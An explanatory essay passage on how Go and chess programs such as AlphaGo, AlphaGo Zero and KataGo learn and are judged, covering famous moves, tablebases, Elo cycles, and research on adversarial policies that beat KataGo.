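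Neighbouring positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so a network trained on all of them could learn to recognise the game instead of judging the position. Silver and colleagues therefore generated 30 million new games by self-play and took one position from each. The network's error was then almost the same on the training positions (0.226) as on new ones (0.234).

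A single estimate from this network was nearly as accurate as the average of many rollouts played by the strong policy network, and used about one 15,000th of the computation.

#### Combining opinion and results

AlphaGo combined these parts in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It explores possible continuations one at a time, and at each position it follows the move with the highest total of

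average evaluation so far + bonus,

where the bonus is proportional to P / (1 + N). P is the probability the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo evaluates it, then updates the averages for all the moves that led there. After thousands of such explorations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

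A move that people often choose has a high P, so AlphaGo's search tries it early. But the bonus shrinks with every try, so the choice depends increasingly on the evaluations. AlphaGo can still choose a move that people rarely would, if the search tries it enough times for the evaluations to show that it works.

The best version of AlphaGo evaluated new positions by giving equal weight to the value network and a fast rollout. It won at least 95% of its games against versions that relied on either one alone or used a different mix.

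AlphaGo played better when it took candidate moves from a network trained to imitate human experts than from the stronger network trained on wins and losses. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people consider a wider range of promising moves, whereas the stronger network concentrated on a single move. However, the value network, which predicted the winner, worked better when it was trained on games played by the stronger network.

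### AlphaGo Zero's loop

AlphaGo Zero dropped human games and rollouts. A single neural network took in the board and its recent history and produced p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate of the result from −1 (certain loss) to +1 (certain win).

The network began with random weights. It then improved by repeating a loop:

1. The program played games against itself. Before each move, it ran a tree search of 1,600 explorations, guided by p and v. The search produced a new set of move probabilities, π, based on how often it had tried each move.
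2. When a game ended, the rules determined the winner. The program labelled every position in the game with the result, z, which was +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
3. Training adjusted the network so that p moved closer to π and v moved closer to z.
4. The improved network guided the search in the next games.

The search looks ahead, so π usually contains better moves than p. By learning to imitate π, the network learned to immediately choose moves that it had previously needed a search to find. The next search then started from better suggestions and could find even better moves.

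#### The loss function

Training a network means reducing its loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from their targets. AlphaGo Zero's loss for a position was

loss = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term, (z − v)², penalises a wrong forecast of the winner. If the network gives v = 0.6 and the player wins, the term is (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If the player loses, it is (−1 − 0.6)² = 2.56. Over many similar positions, the average penalty is lowest when v equals the average result.

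The second term, −πᵀ log p, penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those from the search. It multiplies the search's probability for each move by the logarithm of the network's probability, adds up the products and reverses the sign. If the search gives two moves 80% and 20%, while the network gives them 50% each, the term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum, 0.50, when the network also gives them 80% and 20%.

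The last term is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights, θ, multiplied by a constant c, here 0.0001. It discourages large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorise its training games.

The formula contains no human judgement of a move. The result z trains v directly but affects p only indirectly, because v guides the search and the search supplies π. A move therefore gains probability when the search finds that it leads to positions that tend to be won. In the second stage of the original AlphaGo's training, a move gained probability just because the player who made it went on to win.

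#### Keeping the loop honest

A program that learns only by playing itself could settle into a narrow style that works against no other opponent. Tesauro had warned about this in games without dice, where a program might develop "some horrible strategy" and never reach the positions that would expose it. AlphaGo Zero's developers added random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search, so that the program might try any legal move. They also made it vary its choices during the first 30 moves of each training game.

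A new version of the network played 400 games against the current best version and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. An equally strong network would pass that test by luck about 2% of the time.

To save computing time, the program resigned games that looked lost. But resigning a game it could have won would have put a false result into the training data. Silver and colleagues made it play a tenth of its games to the end, and used these to keep the share of mistaken resignations below 5%.

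AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard human corner sequences and later chose some new ones over them. Human beginners soon learn about ladders, chases across the board in which one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group of stones, but AlphaGo Zero learned to handle them only late in training. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a similar method, AlphaZero, to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

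### Human moves against self-play

To find out how useful the human games had been, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero's. It learned to predict the moves people had played on the Go server, rather than the search's probabilities. They then tested both kinds of network on a separate collection of professional games.

| | Trained on human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, larger network, 40 days |
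|---|---|---|---|
| Matched the professional's move | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

AlphaGo Zero was a stronger player than the human-trained network, although it matched fewer of the professionals' moves. This is good evidence because the two networks had the same design and differed mainly in what they learned from. The games on the server were by amateurs, though, so the comparison doesn't test the best possible human teacher. The human-trained network was also the better player at first, so a program with little time to train might do well to start from human moves.

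The paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winner. Its main text reports that the human-trained network did, but its table, reproduced above, shows lower errors for the self-play network. If the table is right, the self-play network was better at predicting which professional would win, even though it was worse at predicting their moves. Even then the comparison is uneven, because the human-trained network's loss gave predicting the winner only a hundredth of its usual weight, to prevent memorising.

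Another experiment in the paper shows that a program can become much stronger whether its prediction of professional moves improves or worsens. Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same set of self-play games, without human games. Switching to a residual network, a more modern design, improved the prediction of professional moves and added more than 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks into one made the prediction slightly worse but added about another 600 points. A 600-point lead corresponds to an expected score of 97%.

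### Exact answers from tablebases

Rollouts and value networks estimate what a move is worth. In chess positions with few pieces left, a tablebase gives the exact answer, because its makers have worked out the true result of every such position.

They work backwards from the end. To make a tablebase for king and queen against king, a computer first lists every possible arrangement of the three pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move. After removing arrangements that are just rotations or reflections of one another, fewer than 40,000 remain. If White has the queen, the computer then proceeds as follows:

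1. It marks every position in which Black is already checkmated.
2. It marks every position in which White has a move leading to one of those. White wins these in one move.
3. It marks every position in which all of Black's legal moves lead to a position that White wins in one. Black can't escape from these.
4. It marks every position in which White can move to one of the positions just marked, and continues in this way until it finds no more.

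The computer marks a position as won if White has at least one winning move, and as lost if Black has no move that avoids losing. Any position still unmarked at the end is a draw. With a queen against a bare king, White can force checkmate within ten moves from every winning position.

A capture or pawn promotion changes the set of pieces on the board, so the makers complete the tables for the resulting sets first. A separate program then checks that each entry is consistent with the entries for the positions one move later.

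Credit assignment is then a simple matter of looking up the result after each legal move. Any move that turns a win into a draw, or a draw into a loss, is a mistake. In one position with a rook and pawn against a bishop and pawn, a single king move wins, with checkmate 72 moves away, and every other move draws. A rollout would be poor at finding this move, because players who couldn't see the whole winning line would usually draw even after playing it.

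#### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 the chess analysts Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a player with only a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops by setting up a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the attacker cannot break. Chess players long accepted the ending as a draw.

The tablebase showed that the bishops generally win. The attacker can break the fortress, but may need up to 66 moves to reach checkmate or a winning capture, and up to 78 to reach checkmate. No amount of expert agreement could outweigh this, because anyone can follow the winning line from the table and try every possible defence.

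Even an exact answer depends on the rules. In tournament chess, a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the longest wins with the two bishops can become draws. In 1988 the international chess federation extended the limit to 75 moves for this and several other endings, because tablebases contained wins that needed more than 50 such moves. It restored the 50-move limit in 1992, so some of the same moves no longer won.

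A tablebase also assumes that both players play perfectly. Two moves may both lead to a draw in the table, even though most human opponents would answer one of them incorrectly. The table gives the two moves equal value, but a player who wants to win should choose the one that is harder to answer. Rollouts between ordinary players could reveal that difference.

#### How far the tables reach

Each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly sixty or more. The seven-piece tables, completed in 2018, cover about 424 trillion positions and take up 18.4 terabytes compressed. There are about 38 quadrillion eight-piece positions, and work on the full set of tables is still under way. A partial set from 2025 covers about 1.3% of these positions, but that includes roughly half of the eight-piece endings that arise in real games.

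A chess game starts with 32 pieces, so for most of the game nobody can look up the exact result of a position. A program can still use the tables during this time if its search reaches a position with seven pieces or fewer. It can then replace its estimate with the exact result and use that result to judge the moves that led there.

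## Move 37 and other moves that masters misjudged

No tablebase covers a full-size Go board, so nobody can look up whether AlphaGo's most famous move was right. The evidence is what professionals said about it, how the game went, and what stronger programs play in the same position.

### The shoulder hit

AlphaGo and Lee Sedol played the second game of their match in Seoul on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo played Black, which moves first, and its opening was already odd. Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, points to move 13, when AlphaGo left the lower right corner for the top of the board, although professionals would first have extended along the bottom. Move 15 was a forcing move that players usually save for much later.

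By move 36 much of the right side was still open. Lee had just played at Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge, to stake out territory there. AlphaGo answered at P10, on the fifth line, diagonally next to Lee's stone and on the side facing the centre. Go players call this a shoulder hit. (The web page *AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol* puts the move at K10, but that is the middle point of the board.)

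After a shoulder hit, the defender typically builds a row of stones along the side while the attacker builds a parallel row above it. A third-line row encloses two points of territory under each stone, and a fourth-line row encloses three. The attacker gets a wall facing the centre, where territory is harder to surround because the edge of the board doesn't help. Players were conventionally taught that this trade was fair against a third-line stone but gave away too much against a fourth-line one. According to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), professionals considered a shoulder hit on the fifth line bad play.

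There were exceptions. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum discussion that emeraldemon started during the game, one member recalled that the professional Takemiya had played sixth-line moves that conceded territory on the fourth line.

Regan (2016) recounts in *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* that the live commentator Michael Redmond, who holds the top professional rank of 9 dan, first thought someone had relayed the move incorrectly. Redmond would have expected P7, closer to Black's stones in the lower right. Regan himself first thought the actual move looked like a beginner's, because White could answer at Q10 and secure the whole side.

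Fan Hui, the European champion who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, also found the move odd at first, but then changed his mind. "It's not a human move," he told Wired, in an interview quoted in The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google’s AI play Go* (2016). "So beautiful." An Younggil, an 8-dan professional writing for the website Go Game Guru, called it "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit".

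Lee left his chair and used more than 15 of his remaining 95 minutes before he replied. He played P11, directly above AlphaGo's stone, to protect his position further up, and An called this answer "exquisite". AlphaGo took Q10, which Lee had left open, at move 63. Both players eventually used up their two hours and had to play each move within a minute. Lee resigned after move 211, more than ten points behind, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*.

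### What "one in ten thousand" measures

Google DeepMind's history page, *AlphaGo*, gives move 37 "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", which is an estimate of how likely a human was to play it. AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning separately, with its value network and rollouts.

The estimate is rough because AlphaGo's policy network had learned mainly from strong amateurs on an online server, not from professionals. But it is well below chance. The board then had 325 empty points, so someone choosing among them at random would have picked P10 about 30 times as often.

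AlphaGo's search could still find such a move, because a move's bonus shrinks each time the search tries it. Suppose the policy network gave its top-ranked move a probability of 30%. After about 3,000 tries, that move's bonus would have shrunk to the same size as the bonus of an untried move with a probability of one in ten thousand. Hassabis said during the match that AlphaGo could evaluate 10,000 positions a second, so 3,000 tries would not have taken long. From then on, the choice between the two moves would have depended mostly on their evaluations.

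*Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) infers that P10's high evaluation came from the value network, because that network had learned from self-play while the fast rollouts imitated human players. It adds that a second AlphaGo, trained in the same way, might not have chosen P10, because chance decided which games each version learned from. This is inferred from AlphaGo's published design, not from a record of the search.

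### Did move 37 win the game?

Hassabis calls move 37 decisive because, about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place. According to An, control of the game passed between the players several times before the endgame, and he called only moves 151, 157 and 159 "brilliant". Regan wrote that P10 (move 37) "did not win the game", relying on expert commentary that had Lee ahead for several stretches after it. In comments published in Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), the 9-dan professional Yoo Changhyuk blamed Lee's loss on mistakes he made when short of time.

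Move 37 may have contributed to those mistakes by taking up a quarter of an hour of Lee's time. If so, part of the move's value came from surprising a human opponent, and it would have been less valuable against another program.

Lee said he had never felt ahead. Hassabis reported that AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning rose through the second half of the game, while the commentators kept changing their minds about who was leading. AlphaGo won, so its estimate looks better than theirs, but the program that made the estimate also chose the moves.

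The win alone is very weak evidence that move 37 was good. Suppose AlphaGo would have won 80% of the time if the move was good and 70% of the time if it was a mistake. A win is then only 8/7 times as probable after a good move as after a bad one, so it should barely change anyone's opinion of the move. The move was also part of a larger plan. Kierulf credits it with making the odd stones from the opening useful, and AlphaGo ended up with about ten points of territory there. Judging move 37's contribution would require separating it from that of moves 13, 15 and 29.

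Later programs provide better evidence. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo would have inserted another exchange (a move and its reply) and then played the same shoulder hit. KataGo was evaluating another program's move, and its choice also went against centuries of teaching. However, both programs learned largely by self-play, so they may misjudge some moves in the same way.

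KataGo's choice is evidence that move 37 was good, but a program's first choice may be only slightly better than its second. To find out how much the move mattered, testers could have strong programs finish the game many times from the positions after P10 and after P7. If P10 raised Black's chance of winning from 50% to 52%, they would need about 4,800 games from each position for the 95% confidence interval on the difference to just exclude zero.

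### Move 167 and the size of a win

Later in game 2, AlphaGo played move 167, which looked like a plain blunder to commentators and seemed to give Lee a fighting chance. An suggested that people should perhaps regard a slack move by AlphaGo as "a declaration of victory".

AlphaGo had learned to predict who would win, not by how much, so a win by half a point counted the same as a win by fifty. One of its developers explained that, given a choice between an 80% chance of winning by 20 points and a 99% chance of winning by 1½ points, AlphaGo would take the 99%.

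A player who wanted the largest average margin would usually choose the risky line. Wins add 16 points to the risky line's average margin and about 1.5 to the safe line's. The safe line has the better average only if the typical defeat is by more than about 76 points, and players normally resign long before they are that far behind.

Professionals count territory to judge a position, so they notice when a move gives points away. They could be right that move 167 lost points but wrong to call it a blunder, because the margin of victory doesn't matter. But one could excuse almost any slack move this way if the program goes on to win. Showing that move 167 was the safest choice would require the same kind of replaying as for move 37.

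The difference between the margin and the chance of winning also helps explain game 5, which commentators described as close until the end. *Challenge Match*, Fan's commentary on the game, gives AlphaGo's own estimates of its chance of winning as 76% after move 80, 86% after move 106 and 92% at move 144. Lee resigned at move 280, when he was about 2.5 points behind, according to the British Go Association. Even a lead that small is nearly certain to win when few points remain to fight over and the leader makes no mistakes in the endgame.

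### Lee's move 78

In game 4, on 13 March, professionals made the opposite mistake, praising a move that should have failed. Lee had lost the first three games and was behind again. At move 78 he played a wedge at L11, placing a stone between two black ones and threatening to split them. Gu Li, another 9-dan professional, called it a divine move and said he hadn't foreseen it. AlphaGo replied at K10, its position later collapsed, and it resigned after move 180.

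On the day of the game, Redmond called move 78 "really brilliant" and said it had enabled Lee to win. By the next day he had gone through the game carefully and was convinced that the move "didn't actually work" (Garlock 2016, *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*). AlphaGo could have answered at L10, directly below Lee's stone, threatening to capture it.

Some commentators had doubted the wedge during the game. According to a member of the forum discussion *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* (started by apetresc, 2016), the professionals Kim Myungwan and Hajin Lee could not make it work against correct play, but An said he had not seen L10 while watching. In AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (9p)* (2020), KataGo's analysis still has Black comfortably ahead after move 78.

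Even K10 may not have lost the game by itself. In 2018 an amateur had two copies of Leela Zero, a free Go program, play on from move 78, with about two million search steps a move. The copy playing Black also replied at K10 and still won. One game can't settle the matter, but AlphaGo also played a series of very poor moves from move 87 to move 101.

AlphaGo's policy network had given Lee's wedge, move 78, a probability of less than one in ten thousand. The search had therefore spent little or no time on it before Lee played it, and AlphaGo then replied in about a minute, as usual. A low probability means that a move will be surprising, but not that it is good or bad. Google DeepMind quotes the same figure for move 37, which KataGo's analysis supports, as for move 78, which could be refuted.

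Lee may still have chosen well. Solomon, a strong amateur in the same forum discussion, argued that the wedge was probably the best move because it made the position as complicated as possible. In a lost position, every move loses against perfect play, so the most useful move is the one the opponent is most likely to answer badly. Lee's win is evidence that the wedge was hard for AlphaGo to answer, but not that it would work against an opponent who found L10.

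#### An estimate that did not move

AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at about 70% when it made its mistake at move 79. The estimate dropped sharply only at around move 87. In between, anyone who relied on that estimate would have concluded that nothing had gone wrong.

This weakens Fan's defence of AlphaGo's play in game 5. At move 58, AlphaGo played an exchange that let a group of its own stones die, though the dead stones later helped it in the corner. Fan writes that the choice was foolish "from the human perspective of seeking the best moves", but that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning barely changed. But a steady estimate can mean either that the loss didn't matter or that the program failed to detect it. Fan himself says AlphaGo may have missed a chance to secure the win there.

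### Kasparov resigns a drawn position

A famous win in chess rested on a mistaken judgement. In May 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov played a six-game match against Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM. In the second game, Kasparov expected Deep Blue to use its queen to win pawns, as computers of the time tended to do. Instead, it made quiet moves that shut down his counterplay. They seemed to him so unlike a computer's moves that he later suggested a person had intervened, which IBM denied.

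Kasparov resigned after Deep Blue's 45th move. By the next day, analysts had found that he could have forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks from which the opposing king can't escape. Deep Blue had allowed this one move earlier by putting its king on the wrong square, but the game is still recorded as a win for Deep Blue.

Unlike a checkmate, a resignation depends on a player's opinion. Kasparov resigned because he misjudged the position, and that decided the result. All five games between AlphaGo and Lee also ended in resignation. Resignation is a small flaw in the evidence from games, and testers can remove it by making players play to the end, as AlphaGo Zero's developers did in a tenth of its training games.

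Regan, who studies the quality of chess players' moves, estimated that Kasparov played about 200 rating points below his usual form against Deep Blue. Under the Elo formula, a drop of that size lowers a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 24%. Regan saw a similar effect in Lee's reaction to move 37. Strange moves can help a program win by unsettling its human opponent, whether or not the moves are strong.

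### How professionals' play changed

Within months, professionals were copying AlphaGo by trying early moves on the fifth line, according to *Language Has Two Parameters*. In an article by Google DeepMind (2017), the world champion Shi Yue said that the program had "brought many new elements to the game". This shows that expert opinion had changed, but not that it had improved. After all, backgammon players followed the rollouts and gave up slotting even for the one roll where it was probably right.

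*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) measured whether professionals' moves had improved, using more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a superhuman Go program estimated the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the move the program ranked best. If the first figure was 48% and the second 51%, the player's move was three percentage points worse than the program's. The comparisons required 58 billion simulated positions.

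Professional players made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also made more novel moves, meaning moves that had not occurred in earlier games, and novelty became associated with better decisions.

Memorising individual moves from the programs can't explain all of the players' improvement. Shin and colleagues removed every human move that matched the program's choice, and the remaining moves still improved sharply.

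Professionals may also have absorbed the programs' preferences, including any mistaken ones, and this is harder to rule out. The study uses a program's evaluation as the reference label, so a player who had learned to evaluate positions as the program does would tend to score well even on moves that differed from the program's choice. The program is a much better judge than a human panel, because programs of this kind have shown their strength by winning. But the study measures improvement by the program's estimates, not by games won.

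Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, defend using a superhuman program to judge players' decisions, arguing that a program no stronger than the players could not recognise when those decisions improved. They also found signs that people learn from seeing a program's reasoning. A game record shows only the moves the program chose, but a player with the program at home can also see which continuations it considered and how it evaluated them.

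Elo ratings are little help in checking the result, because professionals who all improved equally would still beat each other as often as before. A more direct test would be to have professionals regularly play the same unchanged program for years, with a suitable head start.

Fan Hui's case comes closer to a test by results, because he learned from AlphaGo before other professionals could. He said that playing it had made him better, and by March 2016 his world ranking had risen from 633rd to around 300th through games against human opponents. However, he was only one player, and he might have improved anyway.

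The timing does not prove that the programs caused the improvement Shin and colleagues found, because their study has no comparison group of professionals who never saw a superhuman program. They also leave open whether the programs led players to try new moves and whether those moves improved their decisions. The timing and sharpness of the change make it very likely that AI had some influence, but the role of novelty is less certain.

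*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) compares the structure of positions, instead of the quality of moves, in professional games from 1980 to 2026. For each position, it builds a matrix of how strongly different parts of the board depend on one another. It measures "strategic tension" by the matrix's spectral radius (the size of its largest eigenvalue). A high value means that a fight in one place has large effects elsewhere.

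Professionals who had learned from AI sustained more tension in their games than earlier professionals, and nearly as much as superhuman programs. But tension was highest in tournaments between mixed AI systems, not in games between the superhuman programs, so more tension doesn't necessarily mean better play. The result mainly shows that professionals' games have come to resemble the programs' games.

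The same paper cites earlier research that found players converged on fewer patterns after AI arrived, and that professional openings changed rapidly after AlphaGo and then settled down. Novelty can rise even as players converge if many of them abandon their old openings for the same few new ones.

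## What a winning record leaves unproved

Professionals misjudged moves 37 and 78, but nobody could dispute who won those games. However, a game result shows only how a player did against one opponent under one set of conditions. Calling a program "superhuman" implies more than that, and some of what it implies is false of even the best Go programs.

### Strength depends on the opponent

Suppose Ann beats Ben in 75% of their games, Ben beats Cara in 75% of theirs, and Cara beats Ann in 75% of theirs. If they all play each other equally often, each scores 50% overall, so all three get the same Elo rating. The ratings then wrongly predict an even match in every pairing. Results like these are called non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors.

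Elo ratings can fit three players exactly only if the leads of the first over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first add up to zero. If Ann is 100 points above Ben and Ben is 50 above Cara, then Cara must be 150 below Ann, and 100 + 50 − 150 = 0. If each player leads the next by 191 points, as in the example, the leads add up to 573, so no Elo ratings can fit them exactly.

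The choice of opponents can make this worse. If seven players who play exactly like Ben join the pool, Ann has eight opponents she usually beats. The ratings that best fit the results put her 130 points above each of them and 260 above Cara. They predict a score of 82% for Ann against Cara, but her real score is 25%.

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) found a cycle among three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo that used only its value network, another that used only its policy network, and an older program called Zen.

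| Pairing | Actual score of the first program | Elo prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value-network AlphaGo against policy-network AlphaGo | 70% | 41% |
| Policy-network AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against value-network AlphaGo | 60% | 42% |

Elo picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues fixed this by giving each player two extra numbers, a and b, that describe style. The lead of player 1 over player 2 becomes

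r₁ − r₂ + (a₁b₂ − b₁a₂),

where r is the ordinary rating. The term in brackets depends on the pairing, so it can favour Ann against Ben and Cara against Ann. With it, the system named the right favourite in all three pairings.

A tester can correct for a cycle only after seeing it. Someone who had watched only rock and paper play each other would conclude that paper was stronger. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that a program that seems to lose to everybody may belong to a cycle that nobody has seen in full. They also prove that any symmetric zero-sum game between two players splits into a transitive part, which ratings describe, and a cyclic part, which they don't. Self-play relies on the transitive part, because it needs each version that beats the one before to beat all the earlier ones too. That doesn't follow when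 cycles are common.

#### Are cycles common among strong players?

The main reply is that cycles mostly involve mediocre players. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compares a game to a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of styles that beat each other in cycles. The top is widest in the middle and narrows towards the strongest play, where few weaknesses are left to exploit.

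"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, but nobody would ever play them. Each strategy starts by placing stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes an identification number. It then reads the opponent's number and looks up in a prepared table which of the two should win, and the other plays to lose.

To study more sensible play, one study collected about 1,000 computer players for each of several games, mostly by varying how far a search program looked ahead. The groups of players that beat each other in cycles were largest at middling skill. But the Go board was only 3 by 3, and the players came from standard search methods, not from attempts to find a strong program's weaknesses. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found the same pattern in chess after grouping players by Elo rating, though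 the grouping may hide cycles between individual players.

*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games are transitive but not additive. If Ann usually beats Ben and Ben usually beats Cara, Ann will usually beat Cara, but she may score 80% where Elo, by adding the two rating gaps, predicts 90%. If that is typical, ratings usually put players in the right order, but predictions that add gaps across several matches are less reliable. The estimate that AlphaGo Zero would score at least 91% against Lee Sedol came from such a sum, so the conclusion that AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player is safer than the percentage.

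#### Conditions matter too

A program's record also depends on the conditions of play. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II, beat the professional known as MaNa in private matches while it could see every visible part of the map at once. DeepMind then made it move a camera around the map, as people must, and it lost a live game to MaNa. One game proves little, but the loss made people doubt what the earlier wins had measured. In *Leveling the Playing Field*, Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) use cases like this to argue that no contest between a person and a machine is completely fair.

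The objection may be right, but it mostly affects claims about intelligence. A tester who only wants to know which player wins can state the conditions and hold the match under them. For the 2026 match in Seoul, the conditions included KataGo's four graphics cards, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). A tester who thinks the hardware mattered can change it and repeat the match.

### How to beat KataGo without being good at Go

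In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, its program for the team video game Dota 2. It won 99.4% of its competitive games over four days, but Canaan and colleagues report that one human team beat it ten times in a row. If that team had only the average 0.6% chance of winning each game, the probability of such a streak would have been about 6 in 10^23. The team had evidently found something that the other opponents had not, so the average was no guide to its chances.

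Researchers later found a much bigger weakness in KataGo, and they did it by training a program to look for one. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent, or adversary, whose only purpose was to beat KataGo. It learned much as AlphaGo Zero had, with two differences:

- It played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself, and learned only from its own side's moves.
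- When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network but not see the weights inside it.

The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against full-strength KataGo. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early, weaker version and moved to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning often enough.

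The first adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. It did so by exploiting the scoring, leaving stray stones in KataGo's territory. Human players would agree that such stones were dead and remove them, but the computer rules KataGo used did not allow for this. KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed as well, and the game ended with the stones still on the board, so KataGo's territory around them did not count. Wang and colleagues blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while the result was still open. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games.

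A second adversary, trained against the corrected program, won by capturing stones. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The table gives its results against the ordinary KataGo. A visit is one step of the search, roughly one position examined.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
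| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, where a move takes more than an hour on good home hardware, the adversary won 72% of fifty games. That is a small sample, but the 95% interval runs from about 58% to 84%, so the adversary was still more likely to win.

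The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo converts to a lead of 623 Elo points, yet the adversary loses to amateurs. KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A cycle can therefore reach almost to the top of Czarnecki's spinning top, though completing this one took an opponent built for the purpose.

#### The trap

Kellin Pelrine, a team member and strong amateur player, comments on one game on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. The adversary plays badly from the start, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at above 90%. At move 20 the adversary starts building a small group of stones that any normal player would consider dead.

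From move 74, the adversary uses those stones to begin an encirclement. KataGo surrounds them with a chain that loops round and joins itself. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo could still save the chain until move 189, and Pelrine thinks that someone who had played for only a few months might see how.

In another game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at its next turn. It then rose above 99% and swung twice more before the adversary captured the chain at move 273. In some positions from these games, KataGo missed the correct move even after searching for a billion visits.

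People can use the trap too. Pelrine learned it from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving KataGo nine handicap stones, an advantage that would make a professional practically certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the trap against other leading programs, including FineArt and Leela Zero.

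#### Attempts to close the hole

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trap was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved KataGo. It learned a slightly different form of the trap and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

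In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others, and trained new adversaries against each. One of the others alternated, over nine rounds, between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against KataGo. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

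| Defence | Visits per move | Best new adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trap positions in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Trap positions in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but the first of these adversaries used some version of the loop. The first instead led KataGo to give away two stones at a point where the rule against repeating a board position stopped it from recapturing. This attack worked less well when KataGo searched further.

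The defences did help. One adversary, which needed less than 5% of the computing spent on the arms-race version, won 81% of its games against that version but only 4% at 4,096 visits per move. People also found the improved programs harder to beat. Pelrine beat the December 2023 version by hand, but in the game that *Adversarial policies in Go* publishes, KataGo had just one visit per move.

Known attacks turned out to be easy to stop, but new ones remained difficult. KataGo's network learned to handle the loops it had trained on but did not reliably recognise new ones. A person sees all the loops as the same trick, and a novice can learn to avoid it from a short explanation.

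Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that only plays itself rarely builds such loops, so its training does little to teach it what happens to them. Tesauro had feared something similar for games without dice.

### Superhuman but not perfect

Even without a trap, a program can beat every human and still make mistakes. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that when the best programs play themselves, Black wins some games and White wins others. Perfect players would reach the same result every time, so at least one side must have made a mistake in some of these games.

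Finding the mistakes requires exact answers. Experts had assumed that the two best programs for Awari, an African board game, were almost perfect. After researchers solved the game completely, they found that the programs had played a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

#### Connect Four and Chomp

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, made a similar comparison with programs they had trained by AlphaZero's method to play Connect Four and Chomp, which both have exact solvers. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. In Chomp, they take turns removing a square from a rectangle, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses.

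The program made at least one error in each of the 60 games of Connect Four it played against itself. It chose a best move 78.5% of the time, and its first error usually came within the first few moves. In Chomp, when a winning move existed, it chose one 60.9% of the time on a 9-by-10 board and 47.4% of the time on a 10-by-11 board.

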